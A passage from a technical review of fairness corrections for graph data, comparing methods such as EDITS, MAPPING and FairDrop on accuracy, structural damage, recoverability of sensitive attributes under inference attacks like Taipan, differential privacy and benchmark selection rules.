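| FairWire | 81.1 / 0.0 | 81.7 / 0.0 | 91.7 / 0.1 |

EDITS reduced the gap considerably with almost no loss of AUC, so altering edges doesn't always make links harder to predict. FairWire nearly eliminated the gap, but its AUC was 4 to 10 points below the plain model's. These results come from networks of scientific papers, and the loss of AUC may differ in networks of people.

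Researchers can measure damage to the structure more directly when they know the true network. *Fair GLASSO* (2024) generated artificial data from the friendships in a karate club and tried to reconstruct the network from that data. Randomly moving edges in the reconstruction made it slightly less biased but much less accurate. A method that included fairness in the reconstruction itself was both less biased and more accurate. It was also the only method whose bias and error both fell as the amount of data grew. The other methods' reconstructions became more accurate but also more biased, because the real friendships were biased.

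Corrections that only add edges can still have structural side effects. Marey and colleagues added edges to a network of political blogs to reduce bias between blogs two steps apart. Bias between direct neighbours also fell, but bias between blogs three steps apart rose.

*Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (2026) points out that moving edges, instead of adding or deleting them, keeps the number of edges and the average number of connections per node the same. But those figures describe the whole network, and moving the football team's edges elsewhere would break up the team just as deleting them would.

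Modularity is a better check on communities, because it compares the number of edges inside them with the number expected by chance. *Recovering Fairness Directly from Modularity* (2025) uses it to balance the quality of communities against their fairness when dividing a network. A data holder who knows of some real communities, such as clubs or workplaces, could calculate their modularity before and after a correction. To test for other losses, the data holder could set aside some edges and a few columns before the correction, then compare how well models predict them from the original and corrected graphs.

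## Whether sensitive attributes can still be recovered

Recoverability is how accurately someone can infer the sensitive attribute from the corrected graph. A data holder can measure it by running the same kind of prediction test on that attribute, but here lower accuracy is better. Recoverability matters even if no later model treats anyone unfairly. A bank's clients, for example, may not want strangers to work out their age or ethnicity from shared data. Researchers call an attempt to infer such information an attribute inference attack. The attacker could be an advertiser, a data broker or a curious employee.

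### What the attacker already holds

Whether an attacker can recover a sensitive attribute depends on what they have besides the corrected graph. For example, a network might split into two halves with no edges between them, one containing only men and the other only women, where everyone has the same features and the same number of connections. An attacker with only this graph can see the two halves but can only guess which is which. If one user states their gender publicly, the attacker knows everyone's.

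Sensitive attributes could also be recovered using an outside graph, a similar network in which the attribute is recorded. Patterns learned there, such as which hobbies are more common among women, may also hold in the target network. Song and Palanisamy (2026) point out in *Taipan* that such graphs are easy to get from public repositories, data brokers, web scraping and leaks.

### Checking features one at a time

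Two groups can still be told apart when the Wasserstein distance between them is zero for every feature, as the earlier example of home ownership and guarantors shows. In an appendix to the EDITS paper, Dong and colleagues wrongly conclude that there would then be "no clue to distinguish between the two groups". In the table, A stands for the men, B for the women, and 1 means yes.

| Group | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
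|---|---|---|
| A (half the members) | 0 | 0 |
| A (the other half) | 1 | 1 |
| B (half the members) | 0 | 1 |
| B (the other half) | 1 | 0 |

Both distances are zero, and so is b_attr, but the two values are always equal in A and always different in B.

The claim holds if the features are independent of each other within each group, because the separate distributions then determine the joint one. Features of real people are rarely independent. For example, clients with higher incomes tend to take out larger loans, and the strength of this correlation can differ between men and women.

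The full EDITS objective would also miss the problem, because it handles one feature at a time. If the edges in a large network are unrelated to the features and the groups, each feature's propagated values also have the same distribution in A and B, so EDITS would make no correction. Linear concept erasure would change nothing either, because the group means are already equal. Distance correlation does detect the dependence, but its squared value is only 0.28, which gives little indication that an attacker could infer the group correctly every time.

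### What the neighbours give away

Edges can reveal a person's group even if the data holder deletes every feature. Suppose the two groups are the same size, each person has five neighbours, and each neighbour independently belongs to the person's own group with probability h, the sensitive homophily. An attacker who knows the neighbours' groups can guess that the person belongs to the majority group among them. This guess is right if at least three of the five share the person's group:

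P(correct) = h⁵ + 5h⁴(1 − h) + 10h³(1 − h)²

| Sensitive homophily | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 6% |

The last row is no safer than the first, because the attacker can guess the opposite of the majority and be right 94% of the time. When the groups are equal in size, a correction should therefore aim for 50% homophily rather than the lowest possible figure. At its strongest setting, FairDrop deletes every same-group edge, so knowing one neighbour's group would reveal a person's own.

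The vote is less accurate when the attacker knows fewer labels. If the attacker knows the group of a random fifth of the population and guesses at random when the known neighbours don't form a majority, accuracy at 80% homophily is 71%. Real networks also violate the assumption that links are independent. Most Pokec-n users have no neighbour from the other region, so the attacker's mistakes would mainly affect the minority with mixed neighbourhoods.

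Some corrections leak the attribute by marking the edges they change. In the earlier 100-edge example, the weights for the bias-free graph were lower for same-gender edges than for mixed ones, and FairSIN-G gives extra weight only to edges between groups. Anyone who sees such weights can tell which friendships join a man and a woman. In a connected network, knowing one person's gender is then enough to work out everyone else's. Deletion carries a similar risk if the data holder has already published the original graph, since some methods delete only same-group edges.

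### A distance that limits both attackers and models

Privacy and fairness are connected through a quantity called the total variation distance, T. Take everything that the data contain about one person as that person's record. T is the largest possible difference between the share of group 0 and the share of group 1 whose records fall in any set E:

T = max over E of | P₀(E) − P₁(E) |

It also equals half the sum of the differences over all possible records. For example, suppose each record contains only a person's savings level.

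| Savings | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| high | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

T is half of 40 percentage points, or 0.2. An attacker who guesses "man" for people with high savings and "woman" for everyone else correctly classifies 50% of the men and 70% of the women. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 60%.

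No attacker could do better. Any fixed rule amounts to choosing a set E of records, guessing group 0 inside it and group 1 outside it. Its balanced accuracy is

½ [ P₀(E) + 1 − P₁(E) ] = ½ [ 1 + P₀(E) − P₁(E) ]

which is at most (1 + T)/2, and the best choice of E reaches that limit.

The same reasoning applies to a model that approves loans, because it also chooses a set of records, E. Its ΔSP is |P₀(E) − P₁(E)|, so no model that uses only these records can have a ΔSP above T. A data holder who made T small would therefore limit both recoverability and the ΔSP of any model later trained on the records. When the groups have different label rates, this would also cause the unavoidable loss of accuracy that Zhao and Gordon calculated.

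A small ΔSP doesn't imply a small T, because a model may ignore the difference between the groups. In the savings example, a bank that approved only people with medium savings would have a ΔSP of zero even though T is 0.2. In the two-feature example, T is 1, its highest possible value. A model that uses only the first feature still has a ΔSP of zero, but one that approves everyone whose two feature values are equal has a ΔSP of 100 points.

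T is hard to calculate for records with many features, but attacks give a lower limit. If an attack reaches a balanced accuracy of 70%, T must be at least 0.4, so some model could have a ΔSP of at least 40 points. A failed attack sets no upper limit, since a better one might succeed. T also has to describe the population the people come from, because in a finite list where every record is unique, some rule always picks out exactly the men.

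The attacker and the model may also have access to different records. If everyone has the same features and exactly five neighbours, an ordinary GNN makes the same prediction for everyone, so its ΔSP is zero. An attacker who knows the neighbours' groups can still infer a person's group correctly 94% of the time at 80% homophily.

*On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) proves a matching result for an attacker who sees only a model's yes-or-no decisions. The attacker's highest possible balanced accuracy is ½(1 + ΔSP). In the first section's example of eight loan clients, ΔSP was 25 points, so an attacker could reach 62.5% from the decisions alone.

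A model's scores can reveal more about a sensitive attribute than its decisions do. On US census data, Aalmoes and colleagues inferred people's sex with a balanced accuracy of 58% from a model's decisions and 68% from its scores. When they trained models to satisfy statistical parity, the accuracy of their attacks fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing. Such training hides the attribute in one model's outputs but leaves the data unchanged.

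### Why T = 0 does not settle equal opportunity

ΔEO can be large even if the records have the same distribution in both groups, because the labels may relate to the records differently in each group. For example, a dataset might cover 100 men and 100 women, with records that show only whether each person has a steady job.

| Record | Men who repay | Women who repay |
|---|---|---|
| steady job | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
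| no steady job | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

Half of the men and half of the women have a steady job, so T is zero. A model that approves everyone with a steady job also has a ΔSP of zero. But it approves 80% of the men who would repay and only 50% of the women who would, so its ΔEO is 30 points.

Publishing the labels with the graph can also help an attacker infer gender. 40% of the men have a job and repay, compared with 25% of the women, and the shares for each of the other three combinations of job and repayment also differ by 15 points. Adding repayment to the published records therefore raises T from 0 to 0.3 and the best attacker's balanced accuracy from 50% to 65%. If T were zero with the labels included, ΔEO would be zero for every model that used the records.

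Equal opportunity does little to protect privacy. If 60% of men and 30% of women repay their loans, a model that predicts repayment perfectly has a ΔEO of zero, but with equal numbers of men and women, an attacker who sees its decisions can guess gender with 65% accuracy. Aalmoes and colleagues report the same weakness for equalized odds, a stricter standard that also requires equal false positive rates.

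### How well MAPPING hides the attribute

Song and Palanisamy ran inference tests in their original work on MAPPING. Their attacker has the corrected features and edges, the task labels, and the sensitive attributes of 0.3% to 20% of the people, or about three to 200 clients in the German dataset. The attacker trains a one-layer GCN on these people and uses it to guess the attribute for everyone else.

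The researchers first used the four synthetic datasets that combine biased or debiased features with biased or debiased edges. With biased features, an attacker who knew the sensitive attribute of very few people could infer it for most of the rest, which is unsurprising given how far apart the groups were on those features. Attack accuracy was about 10% lower when both features and edges were debiased, and the drop was nearly as large when only the features were. However, they generated the debiased data separately, so this experiment didn't test MAPPING's corrections.

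On the German dataset, correcting only the edges with MAPPING hardly affected an attack that tried to recover sensitive attributes, since MAPPING prunes few of German's edges. Correcting only the features made the attack less accurate, and correcting both reduced its accuracy slightly more.

The results were less encouraging when they corrected the German graph for gender and age together. The attack inferred age about as accurately from all the corrected versions as from the original graph, and its accuracy rose quickly as the attacker learned more people's ages. Yet the same correction had made a GCN's predictions much more even between age groups.

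Attack accuracy was also much higher for age than for gender, although gender was more strongly correlated with the data. Song and Palanisamy leave explaining this to future work. One likely reason is that most clients in the German dataset are over 25, so always guessing "over 25" gives high accuracy without using the graph. Balanced accuracy would have avoided this problem.

Song and Palanisamy also used a simple attack model without the non-linear functions that GNNs normally apply, so it would have done no better than chance on the two-feature example. Its failures therefore can't show that the attribute is hidden from stronger models.

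### Taipan: learning from an outside graph

Two years later, the same researchers tested a stronger attack, Taipan, which needs no known labels in the target network and never queries a model trained on it. Taipan learns from an outside graph with recorded sensitive attributes, then adapts to the target. It infers several attributes together because knowing one can help predict another. Some parts of its model are shared between attributes, and others are specific to each.

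Song and Palanisamy compared Taipan with random guesses weighted by how common each value is, and with a separate attack model for each attribute. The table gives results with GraphSAGE as the underlying GNN. In each pair, the first figure is the average AUC over the attributes, where 50% is chance, and the second is the percentage of people for whom the attack got every attribute right.

| Outside graph | Target graph | Random guesses | Separate models | Taipan |
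|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | 54.2 / 26.0 | 69.5 / 35.2 | 72.6 / 60.0 |
| Credit | Credit | 50.0 / 41.6 | 69.7 / 50.4 | 61.9 / 53.8 |
| Pokec-n | Pokec-n | 48.4 / 21.7 | 81.8 / 48.7 | 77.2 / 56.7 |
| Pokec-z | Pokec-z | 50.3 / 18.4 | 82.6 / 49.2 | 80.5 / 56.3 |
| Pokec-n | Pokec-z | 50.6 / 18.9 | 73.0 / 37.4 | 65.8 / 34.9 |
| Credit | German | 46.1 / 35.0 | 50.7 / 38.6 | 51.9 / 33.0 |

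In the first four rows, the outside and target graphs are non-overlapping parts of the same dataset. Attackers could infer a lot in this setting, especially on the Pokec networks, without knowing any target user's attributes. Taipan most often got all of a person's attributes right, but the separate models had a higher average AUC on three of the four datasets.

Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat on the second measure. If 80% of people are over 25, guessing "over 25" for a random 80% is right 68% of the time, whereas guessing it for everyone is right 80% of the time. Some of Taipan's advantage may therefore come from predicting common values more consistently, which doesn't raise AUC.

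The attacks were weaker when the two graphs came from different sources. Between the two Pokec provinces, Taipan's AUC fell to 65.8%, and the simpler separate models did better. From Credit to German, Taipan's AUC was between 51% and 54% with all three GNNs tested. These figures are barely above chance, although Song and Palanisamy describe Taipan as still effective in this case. A data holder has more reason to worry about other data from the same source, such as last year's release, than about an outside graph that records age or gender.

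Taipan inferred sensitive attributes more accurately for people with many connections and for those whose neighbours shared their attributes, which fits the majority-vote example. Even when it had sensitive attributes for only 10% of the outside graph, it remained competitive with separate models trained with attributes for the whole graph.

### Attacks on corrected and private graphs

Song and Palanisamy then used Taipan to attack graphs that MAPPING had corrected for fairness and graphs produced by PrivDPR, a method based on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what is published. Lower values of the parameter ε give a stricter guarantee. The table shows Taipan's average AUC in percent. For the unprotected graphs, it gives the range over three GNNs.

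| Dataset | Unprotected | Corrected by MAPPING | PrivDPR, ε = 0.1 | PrivDPR, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 67.3–72.6 | 64.9 | 52.8 | 58.8 |
| Credit | 60.0–65.7 | 54.2 | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| Pokec-n | 70.9–77.2 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Pokec-z | 77.0–80.5 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 74.3 |

MAPPING made the attack less accurate on German and Credit but offered little or no protection on the Pokec networks. On Pokec-z, the distance correlation between a simple GCN's representations and the sensitive attributes fell from 33% with the original data to 15% with the corrected graph, but Taipan's AUC stayed within its usual range. Evidently, an attack can remain almost as effective even when a measure of dependence falls substantially.

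These tests may understate what MAPPING can do. Song and Palanisamy report using the same settings for every dataset, including a weight of 0.000035 for the penalty on dependence between the features and the sensitive attributes. The original tests on the German dataset used a weight of 35,000. Unless the new figure is a misprint, Song and Palanisamy tested a much milder correction. They also didn't attack graphs corrected by EDITS or by the methods that change only edges. Laclau and colleagues tested their own edge repair and found that it made the blogs' politics harder to guess.

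### Whether fairness and privacy rise together

Song and Palanisamy argue, based on the MAPPING tests, that a correction can improve fairness and privacy at the same time. Zhang, Yuan and Pan (2023), in *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, found a conflict between the two and designed a method called PPFR to limit it. Both findings can be true because the researchers studied different kinds of fairness and tried to protect different private information.

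| Work | Meaning of fairness | What should stay secret | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPING | similar predictions across groups | a person's sensitive attributes | the corrected graph, task labels and some group labels |
| PPFR | similar predictions for people with similar neighbours | whether two people share an edge | a model's predictions |

In PPFR, the similarity Sᵢⱼ of two people is the number of neighbours they share, divided by the number that either of them has. Each person counts as their own neighbour, so any two linked people have some similarity. The measure of unfairness is

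Σ Sᵢⱼ ‖ yᵢ − yⱼ ‖², summing over all pairs i, j

where yᵢ is the model's prediction for person i. Reducing this sum brings the predictions for similar people closer together.

Fairness training can also make edges easier to infer. Linked people tend to get similar predictions, so an attacker can guess that two people with similar predictions are linked. Under this definition, only people one or two steps apart count as similar at all, so fairness training pulls together the predictions of all linked pairs but not those of most unlinked pairs. If the average distance between predictions falls from 0.20 to 0.10 for linked pairs and from 0.50 to 0.49 for unlinked pairs, the difference the attacker relies on grows from 0.30 to 0.39.

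Zhang and colleagues present this as a proof for sparse networks where linked people usually have the same label, but their formula for the share of unlinked pairs that are two links apart is wrong. It omits a factor roughly equal to the number of people in the network. For 1,000 people with ten neighbours each, the formula gives 0.01%, but the true share can be as high as 9%. In much larger networks with the same number of neighbours per person, the true share is also small, so the argument remains plausible there.

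The measured effect was modest. On three citation networks, fairness training raised the AUC for inferring edges by 1.5% to 3.5% of its original value in seven of nine tests. The AUC fell slightly in the other two, which used GraphSAGE on Cora and Citeseer. On Credit, where neighbours' labels match less often, unfairness fell by 13% and the risk of edges being inferred by 16%. Zhang and colleagues accept that the conflict may disappear on such networks or under other definitions of fairness.

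This conflict matters most to organizations that keep the graph private and release only predictions. Someone who publishes a corrected graph has already revealed most of the edges, so nobody needs to infer them. For instance, every edge in a graph thinned by FairDrop is real. Swapping neighbours gives some privacy because many of the resulting edges are invented, but it isn't designed for that.

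Hiding the sensitive attribute completely guarantees statistical parity, but a model can satisfy parity and still reveal the attribute, as the age results on German illustrate. *Dikaios* (2022), which introduces a tool for auditing attribute privacy, reports that the privacy risk under in-processing fairness methods varied widely with the proportions of the sensitive groups. Aalmoes and colleagues also cite research in which group fairness made it easier to infer whether a person's record was in the training data. A fairness method can therefore help hide someone's ethnicity while making it easier to discover that they were a client of the bank.

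### What differential privacy adds

None of the fairness corrections comes with a guarantee against attackers who have other data or better models. Differential privacy provides one, though for a narrower kind of secret. Take two versions of a network, G and G′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomized method M for producing the published graph is differentially private if, for every set E of possible outputs,

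P( M(G) ∈ E ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(G′) ∈ E ) + δ

Song and Palanisamy set δ to 0.00001. With ε = 0.1, changing one person's data can raise the probability of any result to at most about 1.1 times its original value, plus δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

This limits T for the two versions of the published graph. Suppose an attacker knows everything about the network except whether Anna belongs to group 0 or group 1, and considers both equally likely. Ignoring δ, the published graph can't raise the attacker's chance of guessing correctly above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever model the attacker uses. This maximum is 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1, but more than 99.99% for ε = 10.

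Differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning general patterns and applying them to Anna. If the published data show that 90% of nurses are women, someone who knows that Anna is a nurse can be 90% confident that she is a woman. Differential privacy permits this because the data would have shown almost the same pattern without her record. Song and Palanisamy note that its main purpose is to hide whether a person is in the data.

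The guarantee also covers only what the method changes. PrivDPR generates new edges but does not remove traces of the sensitive attributes from the features. If an organization publishes people's real features alongside differentially private edges, the release as a whole isn't differentially private. This may explain why Taipan's AUC on the Pokec networks was almost the same at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, since ε does not affect the features. Song and Palanisamy suggest instead that the deleted edges may not have carried the most revealing information.

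Edge-level privacy hides the presence of any single edge. Each friendship may then reveal little about someone's group, but many friendships together can reveal more. Node-level privacy, which PrivDPR aims for, hides a person together with all their edges. It is harder to achieve because removing one well-connected person can change hundreds of edges.

Combining even edge-level privacy with fairness training reduced accuracy by more than 40% in several of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Cora and Citeseer. Their own method, PPFR, instead adds a limited number of false edges between nodes with different predicted labels, late in training. With a GCN on PubMed, PPFR reduced unfairness by 31% and left the risk of someone inferring the edges about the same, but accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.6%.

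Differential privacy does not guarantee fairness, and the noise it adds can make predictions less fair. On the Credit dataset, combining edge-level privacy with fairness training cut the edge risk by 37% but raised the PPFR measure of unfairness to almost 29 times its original level.

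## Whether models trained on corrected graphs are fairer

To test whether a corrected graph makes later models fairer, researchers train the same model on the original and corrected graphs, then compare the gaps between groups. In the 2022 paper that introduced EDITS, the gaps shrank with every GNN tested. Other researchers have since tried EDITS with different models, tasks and networks, with more mixed results.

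### A rerun of EDITS on three datasets

Song and Palanisamy trained three GNNs on corrected graphs from the EDITS developers. They were comparing EDITS with their own method, MAPPING, so they had no reason to overstate EDITS's performance. The table gives averages over ten runs, with accuracy in percent and ΔSP in percentage points. The accuracy column gives the figure for the original graph first, then the one for the corrected graph.

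| Dataset | GNN | Accuracy | ΔSP, original graph | ΔSP, EDITS graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 72.0 → 69.8 | 31.4 ± 9.5 | 4.9 ± 2.8 |
| German | GraphSAGE | 71.8 → 69.8 | 14.0 ± 8.4 | 4.5 ± 3.3 |
| German | GIN | 71.9 → 71.1 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 3.0 ± 2.6 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 87.5 → 84.8 | 9.3 ± 0.1 | 7.2 ± 0.3 |
| Recidivism | GraphSAGE | 85.9 → 85.1 | 4.4 ± 3.1 | 6.8 ± 1.0 |
| Recidivism | GIN | 87.6 → 75.7 | 9.9 ± 2.6 | 4.2 ± 1.4 |
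| Credit | GCN | 76.2 → 75.2 | 9.0 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 3.8 |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 78.7 → 74.1 | 19.5 ± 5.8 | 13.0 ± 8.6 |
| Credit | GIN | 74.8 → 76.7 | 9.4 ± 4.5 | 5.5 ± 3.9 |

ΔSP and ΔEO both fell in eight of the nine cases. The exception is GraphSAGE on Recidivism, where ΔSP rose from 4.42 ± 3.1 to 6.75 ± 1.0 points and ΔEO rose from 3.34 ± 2.2 to 5.14 ± 1.2, though the ranges overlap for both measures. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the rise in ΔSP is about 2.3 times its standard error. Chance would rarely produce a rise that large in a single comparison, but it is more likely to produce one among nine.

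A clearer problem is that the same corrected graph affected GNNs very differently. On Recidivism, it lowered GIN's ΔSP by 5.7 points but also reduced its accuracy by 11.9 points. GraphSAGE lost less than a point of accuracy and became no fairer. The GCN's ΔSP fell by 2.1 points and its accuracy by 2.7, so a data holder who had tried only a GCN could not have predicted the other two results. Anyone who publishes a graph for unknown users would do better to test it with several models and report the largest remaining fairness gap.

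### Finding people who spread misinformation

The original tests of EDITS used models that learn from labels. Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, tried it on a different task, in which a detector gets no labels and has to find the nodes that fit in least with the rest of the graph. They built two networks for this:

- **Twitter** has 47,712 users who had posted about COVID-19, and 468,697 edges that record who follows whom.
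- **Reddit** has 9,892 users of political forums and about 1.2 million edges. An edge joins two users who posted in the same forum within 24 hours of each other.

The features come mostly from the text of each user's posts. The anomalies are users who shared more links to misinformation sites than to real news sites. The sensitive attribute is political leaning, based on whether a user shared more links to left-leaning or right-leaning sites.

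Neo and colleagues ran each experiment twenty times. On Twitter, EDITS made all four of their main graph-based detectors more accurate but increased ΔSP and ΔEO for three of them. One of the three was DOMINANT, which uses GCNs to compress and then reconstruct the graph, and flags the users it reconstructs worst. Its AUC rose to 70.4%, but its ΔEO rose from 4.4 to 27.8 points. ΔEO also rose for four of the seven other detectors they tested on Twitter and stayed the same for the other three.

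EDITS reduces the distance between the feature distributions of the sensitive groups, so Neo and colleagues can't be right to suggest that it makes distributions more similar as a whole and not specifically between those groups. A better explanation may be that some of the detectors hardly worked on the original graph. Two of the seven, DONE and AdONE, had AUCs of 51% and 52% on that graph, little better than chance, and a detector that flags people at random treats both groups alike. On the corrected graph their AUCs rose to 58%, and their ΔEO rose from about 2 points to 9 and 10. Political leaning is strongly associated with the anomaly label in this data, so ΔSP should rise somewhat for any detector that improves. Better detection is a weaker justification for the rise in ΔEO, since a perfect detector would have a ΔEO of zero.

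ECOD, a detector that uses only the features, had the same AUC and ΔEO on the original and corrected graphs. This fits the earlier point about shrinking columns. ECOD scores how extreme a value is by its rank in its column, and multiplying the column by 0.01 doesn't change the ranks.

Neo and colleagues also tested FairWalk, which replaces the original features with representations learned from random walks through the graph. These walks visit members of the less common group more often than ordinary random walks would. A data holder could compute the representations before anyone chooses a detector. The table shows how using them affected six detectors on Reddit, with AUC in percent and ΔEO in percentage points.

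| Detector | AUC | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 45.3 → 50.2 | 17.7 → 0.3 |
| DOMINANT | 60.8 → 51.8 | 5.7 → 2.5 |
| VGOD | 72.1 → 67.3 | 47.2 → 29.5 |
| ECOD | 57.8 → 73.6 | 9.8 → 46.7 |
| VAE | 58.0 → 73.5 | 9.8 → 47.4 |
| isolation forest | 58.0 → 72.5 | 9.5 → 42.8 |

Training on the same corrected features made DOMINANT fairer but almost useless, while ECOD became much more accurate and far less fair. Neo and colleagues conclude that FairWalk consistently improves fairness, but this holds only for their four main detectors. Even deleting the column for political leaning had uneven effects, cutting CoLA's ΔEO from 17.7 to 3.5 points but changing DOMINANT's and VGOD's by only 0.1.

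### Datasets in which the edges add little

The test data may matter as much as the model. Qian and colleagues compared a GCN with a plain neural network that ignores the edges. Their ΔSP figures, some of which appear in earlier sections, are more informative alongside the accuracies.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy, GCN | ΔSP, plain network | ΔSP, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.25 | 36.67 |
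| Recidivism | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.76 | 7.43 |
| Credit | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.26 | 11.47 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2% | 69.4% | 2.76 | 4.76 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4% | 70.2% | 6.57 | 7.84 |

On German, Recidivism and Credit, the model that ignored the edges had a much smaller ΔSP and about the same accuracy or better. On Recidivism, ΔEO was about the same for both models (4.4 and 4.3 points). Because the edges of these three graphs come from the features, they mostly repeat information that the model already has. German is an extreme case, because a client's neighbours give a model almost no information about whether that client will repay. By Qian and colleagues' counts, 59% of its edges join two clients with the same credit label. Since 70% of clients are good risks, 58% would do so if the edges were random.

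This weakens the usual evidence for edge repair. If a method edits German's edges and a GCN trained on the result is fairer and just as accurate, that doesn't show that the method removed the bias and kept the useful information, because the edges held hardly any useful information to begin with. Deleting every edge might have worked just as well.

A plain network trained on the original features, without the edges, is a necessary baseline. On Recidivism, Song and Palanisamy's GCN had an accuracy of 84.8% and a ΔSP of 7.2 points after correction with EDITS. Qian and colleagues' plain network had an accuracy of 88.1% and a ΔSP of 0.76 points without any correction. The two teams used different procedures, but a difference this large suggests that anyone free to choose the model should first try leaving out the edges.

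Pokec is a better test because its edges are real friendships, and using them raised accuracy by 4.2 points on Pokec-z and 2.7 on Pokec-n. Qian and colleagues conclude that the edges in all six datasets they examined lack meaningful information, which is too strong a claim for Pokec. But they found that FairGNN and NIFTY, two methods that act during training, lost most or all of the accuracy gained from using the edges. On Pokec-z, FairGNN had an accuracy of 66.0% and a ΔSP of 2.4 points, about the same as the plain network. On Pokec-n, both methods were less accurate than the plain network, though slightly fairer.

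### Replacement datasets

Qian and colleagues made seven new datasets in which the edges help prediction but also increase bias. Two are synthetic, and three are edited versions of German, Recidivism and Credit. The other two, Sport and Occupation, come from Twitter. In Sport, the task is to predict whether a player plays basketball or baseball, and the sensitive attribute is race. In Occupation, the task is to predict whether a person is in psychology or computer science, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

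The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by ΔSP in percentage points.

| Dataset | Plain network | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 15.8 |
| Synthetic 2 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 74.7 / 1.2 | 73.1 / 31.9 |
| Edited German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 74.4 / 4.3 |
| Edited Recidivism | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 80.5 / 5.4 |
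| Edited Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 75.7 / 6.9 |
| Sport | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 94.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 70.2 |
| Occupation | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 80.9 / 22.8 | 78.1 / 20.9 |

On all seven datasets, using the edges made the GCN more accurate than the plain network but also increased ΔSP. On the synthetic datasets, FairGNN removed most of the GCN's ΔSP and kept part of its accuracy advantage. NIFTY did the same on the edited German data but increased ΔSP on both synthetic datasets. On the two Twitter networks, neither method reduced ΔSP by a large fraction.

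The edited datasets are also flawed because their new edges reveal information about the labels that the model is supposed to predict. To make German's edges more useful, Qian and colleagues removed 4,000 edges between clients with different labels and added 2,500 between clients of the same gender with the same label. A real bank could not build such a graph, because it doesn't yet know who will repay.

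In the Sport dataset, about 92% of the players in one racial group have the positive label, compared with 7% in the other, so a perfectly accurate model would have a ΔSP of 85.5 points. The GCN's ΔSP of 81.1 points therefore mostly reflects its accuracy. Its ΔEO was 3.5 points, lower than the plain network's 9.0.

FairGNN and NIFTY were the only fairness methods in these tests. Qian and colleagues did not try a pre-processing method, but the new datasets could also be used to test whether one can remove the bias while keeping the useful part of the edges.

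### Choosing which version of a model to test

A neural network changes with every pass through the training data, so researchers have to decide which version to keep. They normally choose by performance on a validation set, a group of people held back from training. Qian and colleagues found three rules for making this choice in the code for FairGNN and NIFTY, and applied each to NIFTY with a GCN on the German dataset.

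| Rule | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fairest version above set levels of accuracy and AUC | 69.2% | 62.0% | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| lowest validation loss | 69.2% | 64.8% | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| highest validation AUC | 61.6% | 64.3% | 5.55 | 1.02 |

Changing the rule for selecting a model cut ΔSP from 8.16 to 2.58 points on the same data and with the same method, with no loss of accuracy. A reduction of this size in a published comparison could therefore come entirely from a difference in selection rules. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, used different rules when they compared NIFTY with FairGNN. They selected the NIFTY model with the lowest validation loss and the FairGNN model with the highest validation AUC.

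No rule always selects the fairest model. In another test of NIFTY on German, Qian and colleagues found that choosing the lowest loss gave the lowest ΔSP of the three rules, 1.1 points. A rule can also select a useless model. When they tested FairGNN on the network of basketball players, the version with the highest AUC had a ΔSP and a ΔEO of zero, but its F1 was also zero because it correctly identified no positive cases.

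Qian and colleagues propose a common rule for selecting models, to be used for all methods. Among versions whose accuracy, AUC and F1 are at least 90% of the best values on the validation set, they keep the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. This makes comparisons between methods more even. However, selecting for fairness is itself a correction during training, and it requires group labels. Someone who downloads a corrected graph may not have these labels and may keep the most accurate version instead. A test meant to predict such users' results should also keep the most accurate version, for both the original and the corrected graph.

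### Correction before and during training

The broadest comparison is the 2024 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, who also maintain PyGDebias, a software library of fairness methods for graphs. Two of the team had helped develop EDITS. They tested ten methods on seven datasets, with three runs each, and chose the settings with the lowest validation loss. EDITS ran on only three of the datasets. The table gives AUC in percent, followed by ΔSP in percentage points.

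| Method | When it acts | German | Credit | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncorrected GCN | – | 67.4 / 32.4 | 62.6 / 20.6 | 84.6 / 8.5 |
| EDITS | before training | 60.0 / 0.2 | 61.1 / 10.7 | 92.3 / 7.4 |
| FairGNN | during training | 52.9 / 14.2 | 56.7 / 2.5 | 92.9 / 7.5 |
| NIFTY | during training | 62.9 / 0.3 | 61.9 / 12.5 | 85.6 / 7.9 |
| FairVGNN | during training | 65.5 / 3.1 | 68.8 / 9.9 | 84.7 / 6.5 |
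| FairEdit | during training | 56.3 / 3.2 | 62.5 / 2.0 | 82.0 / 7.4 |

EDITS compares well with methods that act during training. It had the lowest ΔSP on German and did about as well as FairGNN on Recidivism. On Credit, FairVGNN and FairEdit were both fairer than EDITS and had a higher AUC. No in-training method beat EDITS on both measures on all three datasets.

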